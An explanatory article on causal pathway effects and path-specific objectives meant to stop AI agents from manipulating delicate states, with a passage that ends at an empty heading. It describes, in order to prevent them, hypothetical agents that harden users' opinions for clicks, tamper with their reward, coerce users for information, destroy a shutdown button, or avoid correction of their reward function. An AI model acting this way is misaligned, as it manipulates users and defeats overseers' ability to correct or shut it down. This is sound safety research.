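# Permitted and forbidden causal pathways in AI objectives, and the limits on specifying them

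## Causal pathways, counterfactuals and the incentives of agents

A causal pathway is a chain of causes and effects that leads from an action to an outcome. Most actions reach an outcome by several pathways. A contraceptive pill may promote blood clots through its chemistry and also prevent some, because it prevents pregnancies and pregnancy raises the risk of clots. An applicant's sex may influence an employer directly, or through the qualifications that men and women acquire. Doctors and courts often care about only one of these pathways, not the total effect. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), used both cases to motivate a general definition of the effect transmitted through a chosen set of pathways. Statisticians and epidemiologists call the study of such questions mediation analysis.

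The same distinction matters in the design of AI agents, systems that choose actions to collect a numerical reward. Training favours whatever earns reward, by any pathway. A news recommender rewarded for clicks can get them by finding articles that suit the reader, or by shifting the reader's opinions until clicks come more easily. Its designer may want to permit the first and forbid the second. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed building this restriction into the training objective, because it is hard to specify which opinions a reader ought to have and reward the agent for those. Working out whether such an objective has a definite value, and whether anyone can measure it, requires some ideas from the theory of causation, which a small example can introduce.

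### A recommendation and three routes to a click

A recommender picks an article for a user. Call the recommendation A. It affects what the user reads, W, and reading affects the user's opinions, O. The user's clicks, Y, depend on all three. An arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects gives a graph with five arrows: A→W, A→Y, W→O, W→Y and O→Y. Three pathways lead from the recommendation to a click:

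- A→Y: the headline attracts the user.
- A→W→Y: the user reads the article and wants the follow-up.
- A→W→O→Y: the user reads the article, changes their mind about something, and clicks differently as a result.

The designer forbids every path through O, here only the last one, and permits the other two. The example extends one from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), in which posts influence a user's opinions, and both posts and opinions influence clicks.

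The arrows show what affects what, but not how. A structural causal model adds a function for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and its own random noise term.

```
A = f_A(ε_A)
W = f_W(A, ε_W)
O = f_O(W, ε_O)
Y = f_Y(A, W, O, ε_Y)
```

Each noise term ε stands for everything else that varies between users and occasions, such as mood or free time. The noise is the only source of randomness in the model, so once every ε has a value, the equations determine all the other variables. One draw of the noise therefore corresponds to one user on one occasion.

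Everitt and colleagues require the noise terms to be independent of one another. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that some authors use the name "structural causal model" without this requirement. Under the independence requirement, if a restless temperament made some users both read more and click more, the graph would need another variable for temperament, because ε_W and ε_Y would otherwise be correlated.

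An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. The value that Y then takes is its potential response, Y(a), which here means the clicks this user would make after recommendation a. The assumption that the other equations stay unchanged is called autonomy, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues give the example of a treatment that also changes how patients report their symptoms. Similarly, a user who notices that a site is experimenting on them might start to click differently.

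A nested counterfactual uses one potential response as an input to another. Let a′ be a default action, perhaps the article that a human editor would have put at the top of the page. Then Y(a, O(a′)) is the number of clicks this user would make after recommendation a, but with the opinions they would have held after a′. To compute it, we run the equations twice with the same noise, first with a′ to get a value for O, then with a while holding O at that value. If a and a′ lead to different opinions, no actual user is ever in this condition, but the model still gives an exact number of clicks.

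### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take a single user, and write 1 for the new recommendation and 0 for the default. Suppose that for this user W = A and O = W, and that weekly clicks are

```
Y = A + W + O + 3·A·O
```

The last term makes the new recommendation more effective on a user whose opinions have already moved. With O as the intermediate variable, or mediator, we can distinguish four kinds of effect. "Direct" means "not through O", so a direct effect includes the route through reading as well as the headline.

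| Effect | Comparison | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1) − Y(0) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Controlled direct, with O held at 0 | Y(1, O=0) − Y(0, O=0) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Controlled direct, with O held at 1 | Y(1, O=1) − Y(0, O=1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, O(0)) − Y(0) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, O(1)) − Y(0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |

A controlled direct effect sets the mediator to one level, chosen by the analyst, for everybody. A natural direct effect leaves each person's mediator at the level it would have had under the default. For this user, the natural direct effect equals the controlled one at O = 0, because 0 is the opinion they hold by default. In a population with varied opinions, there may be no single level at which the two effects match. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because although an analyst can block the route through O by holding O fixed, no variable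 lies on the arrow A→Y, so the direct route cannot be blocked in the same way.

The natural version suits the designer's wish better, and Pearl illustrated why with a medical case. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if a new formula caused no headaches. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose does not answer that, because people also get headaches for other reasons and would still take aspirin for those. The manufacturer is asking about a world in which one causal path no longer operates and everything else carries on. Similarly, a designer who forbids the opinion route wants the recommender to get no credit for its part in changing opinions, while people go on disagreeing and changing their minds rather than having their opinions held fixed.

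In the table, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to 3, while the total effect is 6. The other 3 clicks come from the interaction term, which requires both the new recommendation and the changed opinions. In a linear model without this term, the two effects would add up to the total. Pearl showed that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. Here that indirect effect is −4, because returning the opinions to their default while keeping the new recommendation takes the user from 6 clicks to 2, and 2 − (−4) = 6. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) sets out one decomposition that assigns the interaction to the indirect effect and another that assigns it to the direct effect. A designer who rewards the natural direct effect from the default has in practice assigned the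 interaction to the forbidden pathway. The recommender then gets credit for only 2 of the 6 clicks, although changed opinions alone would have produced only 1.

### Effects along chosen paths

Natural effects split the pathways into those that pass through a given mediator and those that do not. Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect allows finer choices. The analyst picks an edge-subgraph, a selection of the graph's arrows that contains the paths of interest, and then calculates the effect as follows:

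1. Run the original model under the default action a′ and record the value of every variable.
2. Rewrite each function. Inputs that arrive along kept arrows stay live. Inputs that arrive along removed arrows take their recorded default values.
3. Run the rewritten model under the new action a, with the same noise, and subtract the default outcome Y(a′).

In the example the designer keeps A→Y, A→W and W→Y, and removes W→O and O→Y. The rewritten model is

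```
W = f_W(a, ε_W)
O = f_O(W(a′), ε_O)
Y = f_Y(a, W, O(a′), ε_Y)
```

and the path-specific effect is Y(a, W(a), O(a′)) − Y(a′). For the user above it comes to 2 clicks, the same as the natural direct effect, because the designer has forbidden everything that passes through O and nothing else.

Other selections of paths have no such equivalent. Suppose the designer also distrusts headlines and permits only A→W→Y. Then Y is computed from the default recommendation A, the new reading W and the default opinions O, and the effect is 1 click. The natural indirect effect through W would be 2, because it also includes the path A→W→O→Y.

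Removing either W→O or O→Y gives the same answer as removing both, because either cut stops the new action from affecting clicks through opinions. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give general rules for moving or dropping cuts without changing the effect. These cuts are made only in the calculation, so the real user still reads the recommended article and their opinions still change.

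The calculation uses the new value of reading, W(a), to compute clicks and its default value, W(a′), to compute opinions. Using both values makes W a "recanting witness", so even a perfect experiment on all the variables leaves the path-specific effect undetermined.

### What each kind of data can settle

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort causal questions into three levels. Observational questions concern what one can learn by watching, such as what share of users who received political articles last month clicked. Experimental questions concern the results of acting, such as what share would click if the site gave political articles to everyone. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened to the same people under a different action, given what did happen, such as whether a user who received a political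 article and clicked would have clicked without it.

The same facts can look different at each of the three levels. In a model of a drug constructed by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would, so the drug does harm on average. It looks beneficial in the records because doctors in the model prescribe it mainly for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Among the patients who went without the drug and died, it would have saved about 2%. One can compute this figure from the model's equations, but a trial could not measure it, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

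Experimental and counterfactual results can differ even when there are no hidden confounders. Wang and colleagues repeat an example in which somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads, and the coin lands tails. Calling heads is worth exactly as much as calling tails as a policy, but on this flip calling tails would have earned you $10,000.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower level do not determine the answers to questions at a higher level. Answering them from lower-level data therefore requires assumptions, which can be stated in a causal graph. This also applies to artificial agents. Their trial and error is a form of experiment, so Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, place the effects of an agent's actions at the middle level. Whether a car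 would avoid a crash by braking hard is a middle-level question, while whether the hard braking prevented the crash is a question for the level above.

Avin and colleagues call a quantity identifiable from a given set of distributions if, in every model that shares the assumed graph, those distributions determine a unique value for the quantity and a way to compute it. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is therefore enough to find two models with the same graph and the same distributions but different values for the quantity.

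Two populations can give the same experimental results but differ in their counterfactuals. Suppose that a site randomly shows each user article a or a′, and half the users in each arm click. In one possible population, half the users would click on either article and the other half on neither. In another, half would click only on a and the other half only on a′. The persuasion rate, the share of users who would click on a among those who would not click on a′, is 0 in the first population and 1 in the second. The experiment cannot distinguish them, because both give a click rate of 50% in each arm. A larger sample would only make those estimates more precise.

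The nested counterfactual Y(a, O(a′)) has the same problem, because it combines one person's responses under two incompatible actions. Steen and Vansteelandt make the strong claim that neither observational nor experimental data ever carry information about the distribution of such an outcome when a and a′ differ. Measuring that distribution directly would require testing the same people under both actions, with no effects carried over from the first test. Otherwise, to estimate it, an analyst must add a cross-world assumption, for instance that a person's opinions under a′ are statistically independent of how that person would click under a at each fixed opinion. The independent noise terms of a structural causal model imply assumptions of this sort, which are easy to overlook.

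Some statisticians would rather do without the top level, counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues describe Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic framework for reasoning about actions and their consequences without referring to unobservable counterfactuals. This avoids untestable assumptions but leaves out the nested counterfactuals that Pearl uses to express pathway effects.

### Incentives in a causal graph

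So far the recommendation A has been taken as given. But a trained recommender selects it, and the graph can help predict what an optimal selection will exploit. Everitt and colleagues do this with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three types of node (decisions, utilities and ordinary variables). Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides, and utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. In the example, A is the decision, Y is the utility, and W and O are ordinary variables. The diagram comes with a function for every node except the decision. The agent's policy is the decision's function, and adding it turns the diagram into a structural causal model, to which all the definitions above apply.

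An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence a variable because doing so changes the agent's utility. The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual in which the agent follows an optimal policy, but the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent's actual decision stays in force everywhere else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this replacement changes the expected utility given what the agent observed. In symbols, E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U]. For the user in the table, the optimal recommendation is 1, which gets 6 clicks. With the opinions from the default world, the same recommendation gets 2 clicks, so there is an incentive on opinions. The difference of −4 is the reverse indirect effect from earlier, and Everitt and colleagues point out that their incentive is a natural indirect effect in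 Pearl's sense.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X and the other affects it in all other ways. The agent has an incentive on X if the first copy affects utility.

Checking the definition requires the full set of functions, which a designer seldom has, but there is a simpler test that uses only the graph. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to a utility node. If no such path exists, either the decision cannot affect X, so X(d) is the same as X, or X cannot affect utility. In both cases, replacing X by X(d) leaves the expected utility unchanged. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, Everitt and colleagues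 show how to construct a set of functions that produces the incentive.

The test can rule out an incentive with certainty, but it can only show that one is possible. The path A→W→O→Y would still be in the graph even if users' opinions had no net effect on their clicks. The test also doesn't distinguish welcome incentives from unwelcome ones. Reading, opinions and clicks all pass it in the example, and the designer wants the agent to pursue clicks and to influence reading. Finally, the concept of an incentive leaves out side effects. If the user's changed opinions start arguments at home that have no bearing on clicks, the recommender has no incentive to cause those arguments but may still cause them.

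Applying the theorem also requires knowing the causal graph, although Everitt and colleagues note that part of it often follows from the designer's own choices about the agent and its objective. The theorem shows whether an incentive exists, but not how strong it is, and it covers only one decision by one agent. A sequence of recommendations can count as one decision if the agent is treated as choosing the whole policy, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that it is then no longer possible to tell which recommendation the incentive belongs to. They also describe a common design in which one component, the actor, selects actions and another, the critic, scores them by predicting reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, even though there is no such incentive under the single-agent definition.

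Since the test depends only on paths, a designer can remove an incentive by removing an arrow. The designer cannot remove the arrow from reading to opinions, because it describes how people respond to what they read, but can choose what counts as reward. For their own recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. Changed opinions then have no path to the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on, unaffected by earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would receive if it were offered on its own. A path-specific objective generalises this fix by rewarding the agent for the path-specific effect of its action, which is calculated using the values that the forbidden paths would carry under the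 default action.

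## What has been proved about agents trained on a path-specific objective

Path-specific objectives are meant for environments where a designer can write a sensible reward for some things but not for others. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that it is easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. A reader's political opinions may well be both. A recommender's bandwidth use is not subtle, because the company knows what bandwidth costs and can include that cost in the agent's reward.

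A state may be subtle for any of five reasons:

- There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. Users' beliefs and political views are examples.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- The designers may know the right reward but be unable to enforce it. If the delicate state is the computer that calculates the reward, an agent that has altered the computer may never receive the penalty for doing so.
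- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a trading agent to move the price of an asset could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, as when a society asks judges to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

Better methods of learning rewards from human feedback could help where a ranking is merely hard to describe, but not where the law forbids the reward or the agent can switch off the penalty. Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function is not enough either, as the recommender rewarded only for clicks shows.

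### Stability

Removing an incentive does not rule out side effects, so safety also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet. They also draw a comparison with computer security, where requiring users to type a confirmation before deleting their files makes accidental deletions rare but does not stop an attacker from typing the same words. Path-specific objectives suit systems that accidents seldom damage but a determined agent easily could.

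One example of ordinary behaviour that harms a state can show that the state is unstable. Stability is much harder to establish. For any manipulable state, some action would harm it, so no such state is stable under every possible behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical matter of degree. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already think for themselves under influences from many directions.

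A path-specific objective also differs in aim from an impact measure, which penalises an agent for changing its environment. According to *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), an impact measure is meant to make the agent try to avoid change, while a path-specific objective is meant to keep it from trying to cause change.

### The objective and its guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. They split the state at each time t into a robust part S_t, which the agent may use as a means to reward, and a delicate part Z_t. The agent observes both and takes an action A_t. The next state's parts, S_{t+1} and Z_{t+1}, can each depend on S_t, Z_t and A_t. For a recommender, S might contain users' loyalty to the site and Z their preferences.

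The graphical test for incentives covers a single decision, but this agent makes many. To evaluate the action A_t at time t, the designer therefore assigns all later actions a policy π, the one the agent currently expects to follow. This leaves A_t as the only decision.

Let U be the total reward, and let Z without a subscript stand for the whole series of later delicate states. The path-specific objective for an action a is its path-specific effect on U, relative to a default action a′, along the arrows that the designer keeps. Proposition 1 of the paper covers the case in which the designer removes every arrow that carries the action's influence into the delicate state. The objective is then

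```
U(a, Z(a′)) − U(a′)
```

and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The proof has five steps:

1. From time t onwards, remove the arrows from each action to the next delicate state and from each robust state to the next delicate state. The second group has to go because an action could otherwise reach Z indirectly, for instance by making users more loyal, so that they spend more time on the site and their preferences shift. The arrows from each delicate state to the next can stay.
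2. No directed path now runs from A_t to any later delicate state. By the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the new graph permits no instrumental control incentive on Z.
3. With π in place for later actions, the model is an ordinary structural causal model. Pearl's definition then makes the path-specific effect equal to the total effect of a, compared with a′, in a rewritten model.
4. In the rewritten model, every function that takes the delicate state as an input receives Z(a′), the value it would have had after the default action with the same noise. The total reward after a is therefore U(a, Z(a′)). The subtracted term U(a′) does not depend on a, so it has no effect on which action scores best.
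5. An agent that maximises this objective in the real environment is maximising ordinary reward in the rewritten model. Its incentives are therefore those of the rewritten graph, which has no path through Z.

The guarantee is stronger than the absence of an incentive. The definition of an incentive concerns only optimal policies (an earlier form appears in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, by Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020). In the rewritten model, replacing Z with the value it would have under another decision changes nothing under any policy. The argument also does not depend on how capable the agent is.

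The proposition also bears on intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention formally and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. In the rewritten model, the delicate state is not on any such path. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' interpretation that their agent does not intend to affect the delicate state, though the agent may still affect it.

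The real delicate state, Z, keeps changing, and the agent starts each new decision from its actual value. The agent therefore adapts to changes in Z, including those it caused, but it gets no credit in advance for causing them. In a small example from the paper, the agent will not push a person off a path to get past, but it will take the path if the person has already fallen off.

### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

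To train an agent on this objective, the designer needs a value for Z(a′). Experiments cannot in general determine the resulting effect over more than one time step, so Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to impute the delicate state, or fill in its value from a model or an assumption.

| Method | Imputed delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A draw from its distribution under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
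| State baseline | A draw from a rule for how the state evolves by itself | Knowledge of its natural drift |
| Fixed state | Its current or initial value | A record of that value, and little natural change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. For a news site, the default policy could be to show the stories a human editor would choose, and the designer would simulate how readers' opinions develop under that policy. With a state baseline, the designer skips the simulation and assumes, for example, that readers' favourite topics become slightly more attractive to them every week. With a fixed state, the designer scores the agent as if opinions never changed.

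In the definition, Z(a′) is what this particular user's opinions would have been under a′, with the same noise. These methods instead draw opinions typical of such users from a distribution, so they correspond to an interventional analogue, a substitute effect in which the mediator is a random draw. The two effects can differ in size because a random draw loses the connection between a user's clicks and their default opinions. For example, a user who reads everything would have read more under either action, and this would affect both their clicks and their default opinions.

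Imputing a value removes the incentive only if that value does not depend on the agent's action or on anything the action affects. A site might impute opinions from a preference model but retrain the model every night on the latest clicks. Today's recommendations would then change opinions, the changed opinions would affect the clicks, and the clicks would alter tomorrow's model and therefore the reward, which restores the forbidden path.

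It is not enough for the action to leave the distribution of Z unchanged. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent about to play chess. There is one reward function for a white win and another for a black win. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays, and normally it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but after the swap the agent is always rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

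Farquhar and colleagues add that the imputed value should not depend on the agent's current policy, because otherwise the standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges no longer apply.

### What a wrong imputation costs

Imputed values will often be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an inaccurate value still removes the incentive to change the delicate state, because the agent's score contains no path from its action to that state. The score uses a number that the action cannot change in place of the real state, so no action can raise the score by changing that state.

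A small invented example shows how far this argument goes. A site can recommend local news or a partisan article. The number of clicks depends on whether the reader's opinions are moderate or hardened:

| | Moderate opinions | Hardened opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Local news | 3 | 1 |
| Partisan article | 1 | 6 |

The reader starts out moderate and would stay moderate after local news, but the partisan article hardens their opinions. An agent trained on actual clicks shows the partisan article, which gets 6 clicks, while local news gets 3. With local news as the default, a correct path-specific objective scores each article as if the reader's opinions had stayed moderate, which gives local news 3 and the partisan article 1.

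Now suppose the designer wrongly believes that the reader's opinions would have hardened anyway. The objective then scores the partisan article at 6 clicks and local news at 1, so the agent shows the partisan article and hardens the reader's opinions, just as the click-maximiser does. The estimated effect is also badly wrong, because the partisan article should be 2 clicks behind, not 5 ahead. Even so, the agent has no incentive to harden anyone's opinions. If the article stopped hardening opinions, the click-maximiser would switch to local news, but the agent with the path-specific objective would still show the article, because the article's score would be the same.

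A wrong imputation therefore keeps the guarantee about incentives, but the agent may not behave as the designer wanted. The accuracy needed depends on the decision. If the designer imputes hardened opinions with probability q, local news scores 3 − 2q and the partisan article scores 1 + 5q, so the agent picks local news if q is below 2/7, about 29%. A designer who is confident that the true probability is well below this threshold does not need to know it exactly.

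*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) raises a more serious challenge. In its example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys a weapon. If the opponent wins with a longsword, the player learns about fighting with swords and buys a cheap longsword. If the opponent wins with a flashy mace, the player learns about maces, comes to overrate them and buys an expensive one. To forbid the path through the player's opinion of the weapons, the designer calculates each opponent's score using the player's original opinion. The score for the mace-wielding opponent then depends on what a player who has learned to use a mace but does not overrate it would buy, and the data contain no such player.

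A learned model can attribute the purchases either to what players think of the weapons or to what they have learned about using them, and both explanations fit every observation. If the model adopts the second, replacing the player's opinion doesn't change the predicted purchases, so the agent keeps choosing the mace-wielding opponent as if there were no restriction. More varied data might distinguish the explanations, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that the rare players who learn to use the mace without overrating it may be unusual in other ways. One could be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the game would then base its treatment of all players on that artist.

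This does not contradict Proposition 1, because the agent's score still has no path through the player's opinion. The error is in the function that predicts purchases, which counts the forbidden path's effect as that of a permitted path. The claim that accuracy is unnecessary therefore applies only to the imputed value. The designer can get that value wrong and still remove the incentive, but must be right about how the delicate state and everything else combine to produce the reward. The causal graph must also be right, since it determines which arrows to cut. According to *Incentives from a causal perspective*, some incentives cannot be inferred without a causal model.

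### Taylor's proposal to ignore a channel

The idea of optimising a quantity while ignoring one route to it is older than path-specific objectives for agents. Chris Olah suggested it, and Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, worked out a formal version. Let A be the agent's action, C the outcome and B the channel to ignore, such as the source code that calculates the reward. For two probability distributions over actions, d and d′, define

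```
v_d(d′) = E[U(C)]
where  A ~ d,   B ~ P(B | do(A)),
       A′ ~ d′,  C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))
```

One action, drawn from d, determines the value of the channel. A separate action, drawn from d′, determines everything else while the channel is held at that value. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores better than d. The default is therefore the agent's own behaviour, and a solution is a kind of equilibrium. Such a solution always exists, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Because B is a random draw, this is again an interventional analogue. Two kinds of experiment could supply all the probabilities in the analogue if the experimenter can set B directly.

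Taylor illustrates the definition with an AI that has a shutdown button and four possible actions:

| Action | Utility if B is "not pressed" | Utility if B is "pressed" | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Not pressed, utility 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Pressed, utility 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which gets the AI shut down | 10 | 0 | Pressed, utility 0 |
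| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Not pressed, utility 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button. Under Taylor's definition, no single action is optimal. If the AI shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, in which case it should have made 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button gets pressed, in which case it should have shut down. The only solution is to do each half the time, which gives both actions an expected score of 5, although the actual utility is always 0.

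A fixed default action, as in a path-specific objective, removes the need for an equilibrium, but the AI's best action then depends on the default chosen. If the default is to shut down at once, the button is imputed to be unpressed, and the best action is to make 10 paperclips. If the default is to make paperclips, the button is imputed to be pressed, and the best action is to shut down. The AI gains nothing by destroying or pressing the button in either case.

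*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, also proposes using a distribution of actions specified in advance. The discussion below it raises two problems, one of which is that an unrealistic default makes the agent badly informed about its actual situation. For example, if the default is to act at random, and humans never press the button in response to random actions, the AI will be confident that nobody will press it and will make no effort to check.

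The other problem is that the incentive can return, because the formula in the reply conditions on the state of the button instead of setting it by intervention. An AI could then buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. The AI has won the lottery in every case where the button is not pressed, so the formula gives this plan a very high score. Setting the button by intervention, as Taylor does, removes the advantage, because the button's state is then independent of the lottery result.

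In another case, from the comments on Taylor's post, the button is pressed if and only if a coin lands heads, and the AI sees the coin before it acts. The AI should make a paperclip if the button will be pressed and a staple otherwise. Under a version of Taylor's definition for whole policies, it ignores the coin and always makes whichever object is worth more, because the score draws the button's state independently of the coin. A path-specific objective avoids this if the imputed value depends on what the agent observed before acting. The agent cannot affect a coin that has already landed, so using it as evidence creates no forbidden path.

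### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals for safer agents amount to different choices of delicate state and imputed value. Most of these proposals deal with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The comparison also shows which assumptions each proposal depends on.

In decoupled approval, a supervisor scores actions for their overall desirability. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the score for the action it asked about. Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it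 carries out sees 1 for work and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the bonus adds an average of 5 to the score for either action, so work averages 6 and tampering 5.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, under a policy-gradient algorithm, tampering of this sort does not change the agent's average update. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same bonus to the score for every question. If it raised only the scores for questions about tampering, those scores would average 5, compared with 1 for questions about work, and the agent would again have an incentive to tamper. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

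In the framework's terms, decoupled approval is a policy baseline whose default is a second draw from the agent's current policy, so the standard convergence proofs do not cover it. Uesato and colleagues also found that a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can converge to tampering if it does not correct for asking about some actions more often than others. The feedback is the same with and without the correction, so an agent can learn to tamper even when its objective is sound.

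Counterfactual reward functions also use a policy baseline. Armstrong and colleagues explain them with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own. An agent told instead to maximise the reward function that would have been there if nobody had turned it on gains nothing by writing a new one. In one of their simulations, the agent has to learn from its parents whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent avoids asking, so the question stays formally unsettled, and it pursues the larger reward for banking. The counterfactual agent uses the answer its mother would have given and becomes a doctor.

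*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent with this design can still benefit from making the actual reward function more informative, if necessary by interrogating the user by force. This is because the agent does not know what the counterfactual reward function would have been, and the actual one provides evidence about it. Proposition 1 rules out this incentive by cutting every path from the action to the delicate state, including paths through what the agent later observes. But harmless questions to the user also lose their value to the agent if they work by changing the delicate state.

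Two other proposals use a fixed state. One is the frozen preference model that Everitt and colleagues suggested for their recommender, with predicted clicks as the reward. Its weak point is the estimate of the user's original opinions. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post pointed out that a real site would have to pool clicks from many users, which blurs the distinction between opinions before and after a recommendation. Training on only one post per user would keep the two separate but leave much less data.

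In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has now, even if that function may change later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues test this in a game where the agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. Meeting the user corrects the mistake. If the agent plans for the effects of the correction, it avoids the user and collects rocks, because after the correction it would stop pursuing its present goal. If it instead plans as if its present goal will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

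Both agents use a frozen reward function to score outcomes, but only the second also uses it to predict its own later decisions. Proposition 1 requires this second use because the imputed value must replace the delicate state everywhere, including as an input to the agent's future policy and to the rest of the environment. Earlier work on reward tampering assumed that the reward function does not affect the environment directly. That assumption fails if, for example, other parties can inspect the reward function and cooperate only with agents whose goals they like. The general framework permits such influence and gives the agent no credit for it.

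Farquhar and colleagues point out that all these proposals also require the delicate state to be stable, which the earlier work had not acknowledged. A reward function on an isolated computer meets this requirement more easily than a reader's opinions, which the recommender may affect every time it recommends something.

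## What has been proved about pathway effects that no experiment can settle

Avin and colleagues proved which path-specific effects experiments can determine and which they can't. Their theorem assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph and has unlimited data from every possible experiment, including those that set several variables at once, such as making a user read an article while holding the user's opinions fixed.

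### The recanting witness criterion

Avin and colleagues introduce the problem with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their simplified graph, AZT (A) can cause pneumonia (P) and severe headaches (H). Patients take antibiotics (B) for the pneumonia and painkillers (K) for the headaches. All of these variables except the headaches affect survival (S) directly, so there are four pathways from the drug to survival:

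- A→S
- A→P→S
- A→P→B→S
- A→H→K→S

Researchers who suspect that antibiotics interact badly with AZT might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. This is the path-specific effect with the arrow from antibiotics to survival (B→S) cut. To ask the same question about painkillers, they would cut the arrow from painkillers to survival (K→S). Experiments can answer only the question about painkillers, even though the two questions look alike.

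What makes the difference is a recanting witness. A variable R, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if the graph contains all three of the following:

1. a path from the action to R on which every arrow is kept
2. a path from R to the outcome on which every arrow is kept
3. a path from R to the outcome with at least one cut arrow.

If the noise terms are independent, experiments can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. If some variables share hidden causes, a recanting witness still rules out identification, but the effect may be unidentifiable even without one.

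In the antibiotics question, pneumonia is a witness because the arrows A→P and P→S are kept while the path P→B→S contains a cut. Calculating the effect therefore requires two facts about the same patient: whether they would have pneumonia with AZT, which affects their survival directly, and whether they would have it without AZT, which determines their antibiotics. The name refers to a court witness who changes their story.

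Headaches are not a witness in the painkillers question, because they affect survival only through painkillers, and that path is cut. The calculation uses only the headaches a patient would have without AZT, so two kinds of experiment are enough. One withholds AZT (a′) and records headaches. The other gives AZT (a), sets headaches to each level h, and records survival. The researchers then combine the results:

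```
P(survival) = Σ_h P(S(a, h) = survives) · P(H(a′) = h)
```

Painkillers could replace headaches in this formula, which would make the second experiment easier to run.

Checking for a witness takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The earlier methods that Avin and colleagues knew of searched for a proof that an effect was identifiable. These methods had no bound on their running time and could not show that an effect was unidentifiable.

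### Which restrictions on the recommender pass

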